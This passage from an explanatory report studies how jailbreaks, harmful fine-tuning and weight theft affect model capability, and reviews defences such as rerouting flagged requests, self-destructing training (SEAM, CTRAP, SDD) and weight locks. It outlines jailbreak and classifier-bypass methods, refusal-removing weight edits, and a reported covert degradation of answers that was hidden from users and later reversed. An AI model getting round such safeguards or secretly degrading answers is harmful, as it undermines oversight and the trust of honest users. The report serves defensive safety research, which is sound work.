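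The pattern rests on only five tests and could have another cause. Jailbreaks that add more text tend to reduce accuracy more, and the typical jailbreak adds almost 16,000 tokens (word fragments) to a CloningScenarios question, compared with 1,300 to 2,200 on the other tests, so length may explain some of the loss there. Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking also fits the pattern less well, since it lost only 6% on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning helps the most.

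Misuse often involves long tasks, on which jailbroken models may lose much more ability. Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to an *agent*, a model that works through many steps and uses tools such as web search. The model was a version of Opus 4.6 without its usual refusals. Its average score without a jailbreak was 58.6%, and nine jailbreaks reduced this by 40% on average. One jailbreak reduced the score by only 1.7%, and another reduced it by 75.6%. On the question-and-answer tests, the same model lost 8–15%.

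For example, a hypothetical jailbreak that lowers a model's chance of getting each step right by 2% would lower its chance of completing 20 steps by about a third, if the model never corrected a mistake. Agents can correct mistakes, however, so a real jailbreak could have a smaller effect.

Zhu and colleagues call the agent results preliminary. They adapted the jailbreaks to long tasks themselves, and a skilled attacker might do it better. The agent also slipped from coded language into ordinary language in roughly a quarter to three-quarters of its turns, depending on the code, and a monitor would probably have noticed. The 40% figure comes from attacks that often wouldn't have worked in practice. The AgentHarm paper, which introduced an earlier set of harmful agent tasks, found little loss of ability, though Nikolić and colleagues point out that it tested only one jailbreak.

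### Why the two studies disagree about larger models

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models did not lose less ability when jailbroken, while Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models lost much less. Both may be right, because they studied models of very different ability. The largest model that Nikolić and colleagues tested, the 405-billion-parameter Llama, normally gets 82.8% on the WMDP biology questions, about the same as the 82.2% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the Anthropic study. The tax could stay high up to this level of ability and then fall.

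The two studies also used different attacks. A more capable model can decipher a code that a weaker one can't, so capability directly reduces the loss from most of the Anthropic team's jailbreaks. Capability helps less with PAIR and TAP, in which a separate language model rewords the request. If the rewording drops or alters a detail, even a perfect model may give the wrong answer. Nikolić and colleagues instructed the rewording model to leave the question itself unchanged in TAP and in one version of PAIR, but it may not always have done so. None of the Anthropic team's jailbreaks needed a language model to write them.

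Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question, which probably widened the gap between weak and strong Claude models. Haiku 4.5 most often did best when they simply asked for the answer, while Opus did best when they told it to decode the question first. Nikolić and colleagues did not run a similar search for the best way of asking, so their figures may overstate the loss an experienced attacker would face.

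### How far the results apply

An average over 28 jailbreaks is a poor estimate of how much of the model's ability an attacker would lose, because most of them no longer get past Anthropic's *classifiers*, AI systems that screen a model's requests and answers. Zhu and colleagues tested this with 25 harmful biology prompts on the three models that had this protection. One group of complex codes got 52–92% of the prompts through but reduced the model's ability by about a third. Another attack got up to 84% through and reduced ability by 10–14%. With Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which they consider the strongest attack on deployed safeguards, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost only 2% of its accuracy.

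In the face-value example with a free substitute, a 20% loss was enough to deter an attacker. Someone who had only the complex codes would lose more than that and might stay away, but someone who could use the strongest attack would lose almost nothing. Accidental loss therefore deters less capable attackers more than it deters experts.

The questions were harmless, and Zhu and colleagues assume that the losses would be similar on harmful ones. WMDP has four options per question, so a model that knew nothing would still get about 25% by guessing. This makes the loss look smaller in weak models but hardly affects the result for the strongest one. Counting only the accuracy above 25%, Haiku 4.5 lost about 47% instead of 33%, while Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost about 3% instead of 2%. Choosing the right option is also much easier than writing a full set of instructions, so the agent results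 may be a better guide to the loss on that task.

The models and the researchers all came from Anthropic, which gave the researchers access to jailbreaks, classifiers and an unrestricted model that outsiders don't have. Their conclusion is unfavorable to Anthropic's models, since it removes a reason to think them safe once jailbroken, but it also makes Anthropic's classifiers look more necessary. The researchers expect similar trends in other companies' models and call for replications, but none seems to have appeared yet. They withheld the full text of their jailbreaks to prevent misuse, so another team would have to assemble its own collection.

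There is evidence about how hard newer models are to jailbreak, but little about how much ability they lose when jailbroken. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two models released in June, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describes extensive attempts to get past their safeguards against cyberattacks. The testers used tasks that the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that any failure would point to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. An attacker who completes such a task has reached at least the level of the older models, but the result doesn't show how much of the new model's extra ability the jailbroken model keeps.

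One of the outside testers, Trajectory Labs, spent about five days trying to apply Boundary Point Jailbreaking to a variant of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards. It got some answers to single questions but found no jailbreak that worked across tasks. Better classifiers had apparently made the attack harder to carry out, but that doesn't reduce what someone who succeeds can do with the model.

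### Sending suspect requests to a weaker model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can also deliberately weaken answers by passing suspect requests to a less capable model. OpenAI began doing this with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors detect signs of suspicious cyber activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in that field. The API's request logs show users which model answered, and OpenAI was adding notices to its apps. A forum post titled *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quotes a plan to add these notices, which suggests that the company rerouted some people before it had a way to tell them.

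When a request to GPT-5.6 needs an additional safety check, OpenAI lets the user choose between waiting and retrying with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but weaker model. OpenAI promises that this control will never switch models without telling the user.

Anthropic relies on switching more heavily. Its public model, Fable 5, has the same weights as Mythos 5, which is for vetted partners and has some safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that a flagged request runs again on an Opus model. The user sees a notice about the switch, and the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. Flagged biology requests currently go to Opus 5, and flagged offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Businesses that use the API get a refusal with a reason,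 unless they have set up a fallback themselves.

Newer Opus models also have fallbacks. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 passes dual-use biology requests, which could serve either medicine or a weapon, to Opus 5. Attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning are refused rather than passed to another model.

Anthropic initially hid the loss for one kind of request. The original system card for Fable 5, quoted in Willison (2026), described safeguards against using the model to develop competing frontier models. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make its answers less effective without telling the user, for example by modifying the prompt or steering the model's internal activity. Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) that the company expected this to affect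 about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". A day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. These requests now fall back to an Opus model, as the others do.

This safeguard resembled the hidden safes in Shavell's burglary model because people knew it existed but couldn't tell when it was operating. That uncertainty might have discouraged competitors, but it also gave honest users reason to doubt the answers they received. A visible notice avoids this problem, though it also lets an attacker learn which requests the classifier catches.

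The difference between Mythos 5 without safeguards and Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's cyber tests is an estimate of how much ability a switch removes. Anthropic found that its classifiers triggered consistently on these tests and concluded that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on them, so it reported results only for Mythos 5 without safeguards.

| Task | Mythos 5, no safeguards | Opus 4.8 | Ability lost in the switch |
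|---|---|---|---|
| Build a working exploit for the Firefox browser | 88.4% | 8.8% | 90% |
| Progress towards an exploit in Chrome's V8 engine | 78% | 40% | 49% |
| Find an unknown flaw and gain at least some control over memory | 32.4% | 18.2% | 44% |
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% | 7% |

The loss is largest on building a Firefox exploit, which Opus 4.8 rarely manages. It is small on reproducing known flaws, which Opus 4.8 does nearly as well as the stronger model. In a later system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 also substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the company's cyber tests, so switching to an older model can still remove a good deal of ability.

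Unlike the jailbreak tax, this loss affects only the attackers the classifier catches, and anyone who gets past it has the full model. In the V8 test, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. The UK AI Security Institute needed a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got answers to single cyber questions. After about two more days of work, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably a complete one. In a public competition, about 100,000 attempts against similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 produced two jailbreaks, each for a single task. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that a new classifier, added since the launch, blocks a bypass reported by Amazon in over 99% of cases.

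An attacker who gets caught may still get help from the weaker model. Anthropic built an automated attacker that tries to get models to complete short cyber tasks. It succeeded on 5% of them with Fable 5, but on 57% with Opus 4.8 under its default safeguards. Switching an attacker from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 therefore removes the abilities that only Fable 5 has, but leaves the attacker with a model that is easier to jailbreak. The fallback gives attackers nothing new, however, because anyone could already use Opus 4.8 directly.

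These safeguards also restrict honest users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it could not yet separate harmless requests from dangerous ones precisely enough. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced fallbacks to Opus 5 on biology requests by about 85% in the company's own testing. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, which rules out Fable 5 for professional biology research and drug development.

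Anthropic also charges for some requests that its classifiers stop before the model produces any output, including those about biology, and says the purpose is to disrupt coordinated attacks. In the decision model, this raises $k$, probably by very little for a single request but by more for someone who automates thousands of them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's pages on switching don't include figures for how many flagged users give up, rephrase the request or move to another company's model.

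## Can a model be built to fail when someone retrains it for harm?

A company can send a suspect request to a weaker model only while it runs the service. To make the model less capable when someone who has the weights retrains it, the company has to build that effect into the weights.

Ordinary models lose very little capability when someone retrains them for harm. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, eight of which involved fine-tuning. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10%. An automated judge rated the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how far they complied and how specific and convincing they were.

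Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Ordinary models with 7–8 billion parameters reached 0.86–0.90, and a few trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results. In the decision model, this puts $d$ at 0.1 or less for an attacker willing to try several settings, below the loss of 0.2 needed to deter anyone in the face-value example.

Careless retraining can damage a model's abilities far more. When Hossain and colleagues chose settings for harmfulness alone, with no limit on lost ability, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. The judge still rated the model as harmful because it was willing to answer and sounded convincing. But this loss of ability is accidental, like most of the jailbreak tax, and easy to avoid. Public ability tests are free, so the attacker can run one, discard the damaged model and choose gentler settings.

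### Why designers target general ability

A developer might try to remove only a model's harmful abilities. *CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested two defences meant to do this by erasing harmful knowledge from a finished model. The researchers applied them to Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, then retrained the protected models on 500 harmful examples. The defences slowed the attack at first, but after about 400 training steps the models were roughly as harmful as one with no defence.

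Yi and colleagues blame the model's general ability to learn. Erasing particular knowledge leaves that ability in place, and the attacker uses it to teach the model the same things again. They conclude that a defence should make the attacker lose the general ability too. (Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data from the start is a different approach, and belongs with defences against theft.)

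In *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by relaxing the goal of safety training. They require only that the model not produce harmful answers, rather than that it refuse, so a model that can no longer follow any instructions meets the standard.

### Rehearsing the attack

The earliest of these designs, which Henderson and colleagues call *meta-learned adversarial censoring*, has a narrower aim. They tested it in 2023 on short professional biographies, using BERT-tiny, a very small language model that sorts texts into categories. The legitimate task was identifying a person's profession, and identifying their gender stood in for the harmful one. They replaced the pronouns with "they" and "their" because otherwise even an untrained model could learn to identify gender from ten examples, so a pretrained model would have had little advantage to remove.

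Training repeats a cycle 50,000 times:

1. Starting from the current weights, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model on the harmful task for a few steps. The attacker's learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and final layer are themselves trained to make the attack succeed.
2. The program measures how well the model performs the harmful task after each of these steps.
3. It then changes the original weights in the direction that would have made the simulated attack go worse, and that also makes the model better at the legitimate task.

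A model could appear to fail completely in this exercise by learning to swap the labels, calling every man a woman and every woman a man. An attacker could then reverse its answers and have a perfect classifier, so the simulated attacker also gets to correct for swapped labels.

In the real test, the attacker had 50 attempts to find good settings, with up to 1,000 training steps per attempt. After this retraining, the protected model identified gender about as well as a model that started from random weights, regardless of the number of examples. Rehearsing only 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to achieve this. A simpler method, which removes gender information without rehearsing fine-tuning, had no visible effect once the attacker retrained the model.

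The protected model remained good at identifying professions. After further fine-tuning on a small number of examples of that task, it did better than ordinary BERT-tiny. Henderson and colleagues point out that the comparison favours their model because it had already trained on professions during the protection stage. They did not test whether it could still learn other harmless tasks.

Despite the name "self-destructing", this procedure makes the model worse only at the blocked task. An attacker who fails to turn it into a gender classifier may still be able to use it for other purposes. The developer also has to know the harmful task in advance and collect examples of it.

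Other researchers later adapted the idea to large language models and called their method TAR. Hossain and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B that TAR's developers had protected with it. The protection reduced the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but even before any attack, the model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the unprotected version. Eight points of that gap came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. Honest users would have lost far more from this protection than attackers did. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, average harmfulness under malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and didn't improve on the other two.

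### Setting harmful training against ordinary training

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents SEAM, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning damage the whole model. SEAM exploits how fine-tuning works. Training measures a *loss*, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to the desired answer. It then computes the *gradient*, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way.

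SEAM prepares a model by minimising the sum

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{ul}}(\theta) + \alpha L_{\text{up}}(\theta) + \beta L_{\text{sd}}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and

$$L_{\text{ul}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harm}}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big], \qquad L_{\text{up}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{refuse}}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big], \qquad L_{\text{sd}} = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|}$$

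Here $\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$ is the loss when the desired answer to prompt $x$ is $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a set of examples.

The *self-destructive* term, $L_{\text{sd}}$, sets the trap. $g_a$ is the gradient on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient on ordinary ones. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Minimising it pushes them apart. If an attacker then takes a small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the harmful loss, the ordinary loss changes by about

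$$-\eta\, g_a \cdot g_b$$

With opposed gradients this is a positive number, so the model gets worse at ordinary tasks as it gets better at harmful ones.

A short attack might not do much damage this way. The *unlearning* term, $L_{\text{ul}}$, has a minus sign, so minimising it makes harmful answers less likely. The attacker then starts further from the goal and has to take more of the damaging steps. (In practice, Wang and colleagues take a logarithm of this term so that it doesn't wreck the model during preparation.)

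The *utility preservation* term, $L_{\text{up}}$, trains the model to answer harmful prompts with refusals. Wang and colleagues found that it also keeps the model stable while the unlearning term alters it. Without this term, the model performed close to chance before any attack. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each term, and the main experiments use $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.01$.

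The calculation about small steps applies near the starting weights. The gradients change as the attacker moves away, and nothing in the sum directly controls how they line up later, so experiments are needed to test whether the trap survives a long attack.

Wang and colleagues tested SEAM mainly on Llama 2 7B. They used 1,000 harmful examples, tried five attack strengths, and repeated each attack 20 times. The table gives a classifier's harmfulness score, from 0 to 100, and average accuracy on four general tests, where guessing would score roughly 25%.

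| Harmful fine-tuning | Ordinary model: harmfulness | Ordinary model: accuracy | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 51.6% | 5.0 | 50.8% |
| Weakest | 47.3 | 51.7% | 2.6 | 47.9% |
| Second | 77.5 | 50.6% | 3.1 | 42.7% |
| Third | 80.4 | 49.7% | 5.5 | 39.3% |
| Fourth | 78.8 | 49.8% | 0.2 | 25.8% |
| Strongest | 79.5 | 50.2% | 0.0 | 26.6% |

The ordinary model loses its safeguards but keeps almost all of its ability. The SEAM model keeps refusing under weak attacks. Under strong ones it stops working and answers prompts with strings of unconnected words such as "to", "the" and "and". When Wang and colleagues removed the self-destructive term, the model stayed accurate after the attacks, so that term seems to cause the collapse.

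Honest users could also trigger a trap like this. Hossain and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals, which suggests that harmless and harmful training can move the weights in similar directions. In SEAM's tests, harmless fine-tuning did not trigger the trap. Afterwards, the protected model scored 94.4% on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, against 94.0% for the ordinary model. It scored 89.7% against 90.0% on sorting news stories, and 17.3% against 18.8% on school mathematics. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the protected model on 2,000 prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, which are probably the harmless data most likely to trigger the trap. Its general accuracy rose slightly, from 50.8% to 52.4%.

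The results were less consistent on four other models. Wang and colleagues count a protected model as compromised if its harmfulness score is above 10 and its accuracy is above 30%. By that standard, one of the five attack strengths compromised Llama 3.2 3B (harmfulness 17.5, accuracy 40.4%) and another compromised Llama 3.1 8B (12.6 and 35.5%). Both models were still far less harmful than their unprotected versions, which scored about 78 under the same attacks. The protection also reduced the 8B model's accuracy from 61.5% to 55.2% before any attack, a relative loss of about 10% for every user.

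### Training the model to collapse one step ahead

CTRAP also simulates an attack, as Henderson and colleagues' method does, but it trains the simulated victim to fail at everything. Yi and colleagues minimise

$$\ell(\theta; D_{\text{align}}) + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - s\,\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; D_{\text{harm}});\ D_{\text{general}}\big)$$

The first part is ordinary safety training. In the second, $\theta - s\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta; D_{\text{harm}})$ gives the weights the model would have after one harmful training step of size $s$. The collapse loss is low when a model with those weights answers every ordinary prompt by repeating a fixed word. The finished model should therefore behave normally, but harmful training should move its weights toward those of a nearby broken model. Yi and colleagues used "error" for the fixed word, and some of their retrained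 models do begin a sentence and then repeat "error".

They had in mind a fine-tuning service where customers upload data and a company does the training. The attacker can choose the examples but not the training settings. The next table shows the share of answers to harmful prompts that a classifier judged harmful after fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples. It also shows accuracy on school mathematics after fine-tuning on harmless examples from that subject.

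| Model | Harmful answers, ordinary model | Harmful answers, CTRAP | Mathematics, ordinary model | Mathematics, CTRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.5% | 11.3% | 50.7% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 36.7% | 1.6% | 60.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 52.6% | 30.7% | 10.9% | 10.8% |

Honest customers lose little accuracy, at least on the three tasks that Yi and colleagues tested. On average, their model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary model on film reviews, slightly less accurate on news and equally accurate on mathematics.

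On Llama 2, the share of harmful answers stayed below 4% after training on up to 300 harmful examples, then rose to 12.8% with 400 and 30.7% with 500. This is a problem for the theory, because a trap that breaks the model progressively should leave it less harmful as the attacker trains on more data. On this model, the attack seems to have been overcoming the trap.

It is also hard to tell how much ability the attacked models lost. Yi and colleagues measured harmful answers and accuracy on the harmless tasks, and showed the collapse itself with training curves and sample answers. The curves are hard to interpret because the collapse loss should, by definition, fall as a model collapses, but Yi and colleagues describe it as rising and treat the rise as a sign that the trap has activated. The sample answers are clearer, but a few samples aren't enough to measure $d$ before or after an attack.

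### Answering harmful questions with coffee recipes

In Self-Degraded Defense, or SDD, Chen and colleagues fine-tune a model in the usual way on harmful questions paired with well-written but unrelated answers. One of their examples pairs a question about killing a person with instructions for making coffee. The method needs no simulated attacks or special gradients, and a developer can use it at any stage of training.

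Fine-tuning a model to give harmful answers makes its original answers to the same questions less likely. If the model originally refused those questions, it stops refusing, which is what the attacker wants. Chen and colleagues argue that a model that originally responded to them with good answers about coffee would instead lose its ability to write good answers.

That last step is doubtful. An attacker's training makes coffee instructions a less likely reply to a question about killing, but it needn't make them a less likely reply to a question about coffee, and language models are good at telling the two questions apart. Chen and colleagues support their argument with a theorem about a simplified model, in which some features of the data help with general tasks and others mislead. They prove that harmful fine-tuning lowers general accuracy under some conditions, but not that a real language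 model meets those conditions after training on mismatched answers.

Chen and colleagues report that, in their experiments, the defended model's general abilities fell significantly after malicious fine-tuning, but the model kept them after harmless fine-tuning.

An independent test contradicts the first of these findings. Hossain and colleagues applied SDD to three models, using Chen and colleagues' recommended settings, and attacked them with the same search over 40 settings. On Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, average harmfulness under malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the same model's score without SDD.

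The search is directly relevant to self-degradation because it excluded any attack that lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by more than 10%. The attackers still found settings that removed the safeguards within that limit, so harmful retraining did not always ruin the protected models. Hossain and colleagues used their own implementation of SDD, and a flaw in it could have made the defence look weaker than it is. The comparison did not include SEAM or CTRAP.

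### What a failed attempt costs

Wang and colleagues describe SEAM as a deterrent that leaves attackers in a "no-win situation". They tested this by trying to repair a collapsed model, retraining it on 10,000 examples with about 50 times the computing power of the original attack. Accuracy went from 24.5% to at most 25.8%, compared with 51.6% for the ordinary model. They conclude that a full repair might cost as much as training a model from scratch.

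An attacker has no reason to repair a collapsed model, because the original file is still on their disk and they can load it again and try other settings. They lose only the training run that caused the collapse.

In the decision model, a trap lowers $p$, the chance that an attempt produces a useful model, and so raises the average cost of a success, $k/p$. This deters people only if attempts are expensive or almost always fail. But attempts can be very cheap. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that ten harmful examples and less than $0.20 were enough to strip the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. If a trap defeated 39 of every 40 attempts at that price, a success would cost about $8 on average. Retraining a much larger model costs more, but the attacker can still keep the best of many attempts.

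An attacker who sees a model print "error" or strings of prepositions also knows at once that something has gone wrong. This should deter misuse better than a jailbroken model whose wrong answers look right, because nobody will mistake the ruined model for a success. But it also makes the search for settings that work easier, because the attacker can discard a failure within minutes and learn which settings to avoid.

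Someone who follows a standard retraining recipe and gets gibberish without knowing why might give up, but a skilled attacker would probably adjust the settings. Once one person succeeds and posts the altered weights online, others can download them without having to retrain the model themselves.

### Ways around the trap

To test whether SEAM works only against the kinds of retraining it was designed for, Wang and colleagues built it with 7 of the 14 categories in a collection of harmful questions and attacked it with the other 7. Strong attacks still made the model collapse. The weakest attack produced a harmfulness score of 11.7 and left accuracy at 49.7%, which counts as compromised by their own standard. Even so, that score was less than half the ordinary model's 27.1 under the same attack.

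The researchers also tried attacks designed to preserve the model's abilities. When a fifth of the training data was harmful and the rest ordinary, the SEAM model did not self-destruct and kept an accuracy of 50.8%. Its harmfulness score was 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the ordinary model. Adding a penalty for getting worse at ordinary tasks left accuracy at 44.6% and harmfulness at 9.4. Slower, longer retraining left accuracy at 39.2% and harmfulness at 9.9, although continuing it eventually destroyed the model.

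These results support SEAM as a barrier, because the attacker is left with a capable model that still refuses most harmful requests. They are weaker evidence that losing capability deters misuse, because the model lost little or no capability in some of these attacks. Several scores are also just below the cut-off of 10, so a somewhat better attack could push them over it. Wang and colleagues leave for future work attacks that pursue one harmful task while preserving the model's other abilities, which is presumably what a serious attacker would want.

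Wang and colleagues tried an attack that involves no retraining and instead edits the weights directly to suppress refusals. It succeeded 99% of the time on the ordinary Llama 2 model and 98% of the time on the SEAM model. The trap depends on the attacker following gradients, which this attack doesn't do. Further training on longer and more varied refusals reduced the success rate to 36%, but that is an ordinary safeguard unrelated to self-destruction. They measured how often the edited model complied, not how capable it remained, but an attacker who knows about the trap would still try this method first.

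Outside teams have often found defences against retraining weaker than their designers reported. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers proposing such defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps. When other teams attacked the defences, the best of them withstood several hundred. The results for SEAM and CTRAP come from their designers, so they warrant somewhat less confidence.

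The models tested are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters in Wang and colleagues' experiments and 9 billion in Yi and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that SEAM works on very large models.

A company's fine-tuning service looks like a better place for such a trap. The company keeps the original weights, so an attacker whose model collapses has to submit another job, pay again and risk losing the account. The attacker also can't edit the weights directly, and the company can limit how long anyone trains. Hossain and colleagues found that such limits can greatly improve Booster, a defence that trains a model to resist harmful updates rather than to collapse. They capped the attack at 64 training steps, made only 2% of the data harmful and tuned the defence for these conditions. Booster then reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after an attack from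 0.56 to 0.07, but that of Llama 3 8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against a full-strength attack, it was largely ineffective on every model.

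## Can stolen weights be made worthless to the thief?

A thief who copies a model's weights gets more than someone who finds a jailbreak. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers give up when they publish weights, and nearly all of it applies to theft too. Whoever holds the weights can switch off any filter that runs alongside the model, because the filter is a separate program. The developer can't monitor their use, cut it off, or fix a fault in their copy. When outside testers found that a 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It had no such option for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

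A thief would also escape the measures that send suspect requests to a weaker model. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights, for example, could use the full model for every request. Any refusals Anthropic trained into the weights would remain, but retraining can remove them.

The developer may discover and block a jailbreak, but a thief can use a stolen copy for as long as they want and for any number of tasks. In the decision model, theft can therefore be worthwhile even when $k$ is very large. After the theft, the main expense is computers powerful enough to run the model.

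Self-destructing models offer little protection after a theft, because only harmful retraining triggers the self-destruction. A thief who wants to write software with the model, or sell cheap access to it, can run it as it is.

### Locks that need a key

A developer could instead store the weights in a form that works only with a secret key. Most proposals for this come from research on piracy. *Deep-Lock* (Alam, Saha and colleagues, 2020) is designed for a company that sells licences for its model and wants to stop people from using it without paying.

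Deep-Lock encrypts every weight separately, with keys that it derives from one master key. If $w$ is a weight in binary form and $k$ is the key for that weight, the locked weight is

$$w' = S[\,w \oplus k\,]$$

The operation $\oplus$ flips each bit of $w$ where $k$ has a 1, and $S$ is a fixed substitution table from ordinary encryption. The master key is stored in a trusted hardware module. Every query requires the key, so no unlocked copy of the model stays in memory for a thief to take.

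Alam and colleagues encrypted the weights of three small image classifiers, the largest with 1.25 million weights. With a wrong key, the classifiers did no better than guessing, and retraining them on 10% of the original data didn't help. The retraining result is less impressive than it looks, because an attacker with that much data would probably do better to discard the encrypted weights and train a new classifier. When the model had an earlier kind of lock, 10% of the data was enough for an attacker to reach 82% accuracy on pictures of clothing. For a large language model, though, starting again is so expensive that a lock with this effect would remove nearly all the value of the theft.

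Locks of this kind can fail when the owner updates the model. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) retrained a model under each of three earlier locks to recognise new kinds of image, and the updated versions worked without the key, with 76–93% accuracy. Their design, AdaLoc, uses part of the model as the key. It selects the 5% of weights that belong to the most influential neurons, sets them to zero in the copy that others can see, and keeps the true values in a protected area of the processor. Later training changes only those values, so the rest of the model stays useless without them.

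An image model locked with AdaLoc identified 88.9% of pictures correctly with the key and 1.0% without it, no better than guessing among the 100 categories. BERT, an older language model, sorted 87.2% of news stories correctly with the key and 25.3% without it, also about the level of guessing. An attacker who retrained locked image models on a fifth of the data reached at most 28.3% accuracy, compared with 92.6% for an authorised user.

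AdaLoc has not yet been shown to work on models that generate text. Wang and colleagues tested it only on classifiers, and they acknowledge that ability may be more spread out in generative models. Size is another obstacle, because they say a protected program typically has about 10 megabytes of secure memory, while 5% of a model with 70 billion weights would take up about 7 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

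*LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a lock for generative models. These models tolerate damage well. Removing a quarter of the layers from one Llama model, for example, makes it only slightly worse. LLA therefore targets a small number of neurons that produce unusually large values and that the model depends on heavily. It spreads their influence evenly over a larger group, so that a thief can't restore the model by fixing only the most important neurons, and then shuffles the group's outputs. A small circuit on the AI chip holds the key and puts the outputs back in order.

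Li and colleagues tested LLA on four language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. A wrong key made all of them unusable. With a 7,168-bit key, the lock added less than 0.1% to the computation. In the strongest attacks, the thief had the locked weights and could compare their output with that of a working copy. These attacks returned up to 86% of the shuffled neurons to their places when the lock covered 256 neurons, but no more than 38% when it covered 8,192. Each attack ran for two hours on a workstation with one graphics processor, so the results are weak evidence of what a well-funded group could do in several months.

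### If the key leaks too

All three designs assume that the thief can't get the key. AdaLoc's key is the missing weights, so a thief who obtained them could write them back and have an ordinary model file. A thief with the LLA key could undo the shuffle in software and run the model on any suitable machine. Either thief could then post the unlocked model online, and nobody who downloaded it would need a key. The owner can change the key for future versions, but this doesn't protect a copy that has already leaked.

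The thief may not need the key if an unlocked copy exists. A developer has to train the model before locking it, and may keep the original for further training. Locks are therefore most useful for copies that leave the developer's systems, such as those on customers' machines or in rented data centres. They offer less protection against an employee who can access the original.

In the decision model, a key lock lowers $p$, the chance that the whole attempt succeeds. If a thief has a 50% chance of getting the weights and an independent 20% chance of getting the key, the chance of getting both is 10%. In the face-value example, where the attempt costs 5 and a free substitute has a capability of 70, the lock reduces the expected gain from 15 to 3, which is less than the cost, so the theft is no longer worthwhile. Without a substitute, the expected gain is still 10 and the thief goes ahead. If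 the weights and the key are on the same network, the two chances are not independent, and the lock lowers $p$ by much less.

### Weights that run normally but are costly to retrain

Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, take a different approach at Apple. Their method, DLR-Lock, is for models that the developer releases openly. Anyone can run the model without a key, but adapting it to a new purpose costs more. They express this as a requirement that

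$$C(\text{locked} \to p) \ \ge\ \kappa \, C(\text{original} \to p)$$

where $C(\cdot \to p)$ is the lowest cost, in processor time, of retraining a model until it reaches performance $p$ on some task. The lock is stronger the further $\kappa$ is above 1.

DLR-Lock exploits a difference between running a model and training it. A running model can discard each intermediate result once the next layer has used it. In training, the computer needs those results again to work out how to change the weights, so it must store or recalculate them. Sakamoto and colleagues replace each of certain blocks in the model with a chain of about 140 to 150 very thin layers, which holds roughly as many weights as the block and imitates its output. Running the chain takes about as much arithmetic as running the block, but training it requires storing or recalculating many more intermediate results. Retraining the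 locked model also tends to be unstable with settings that work well for the original.

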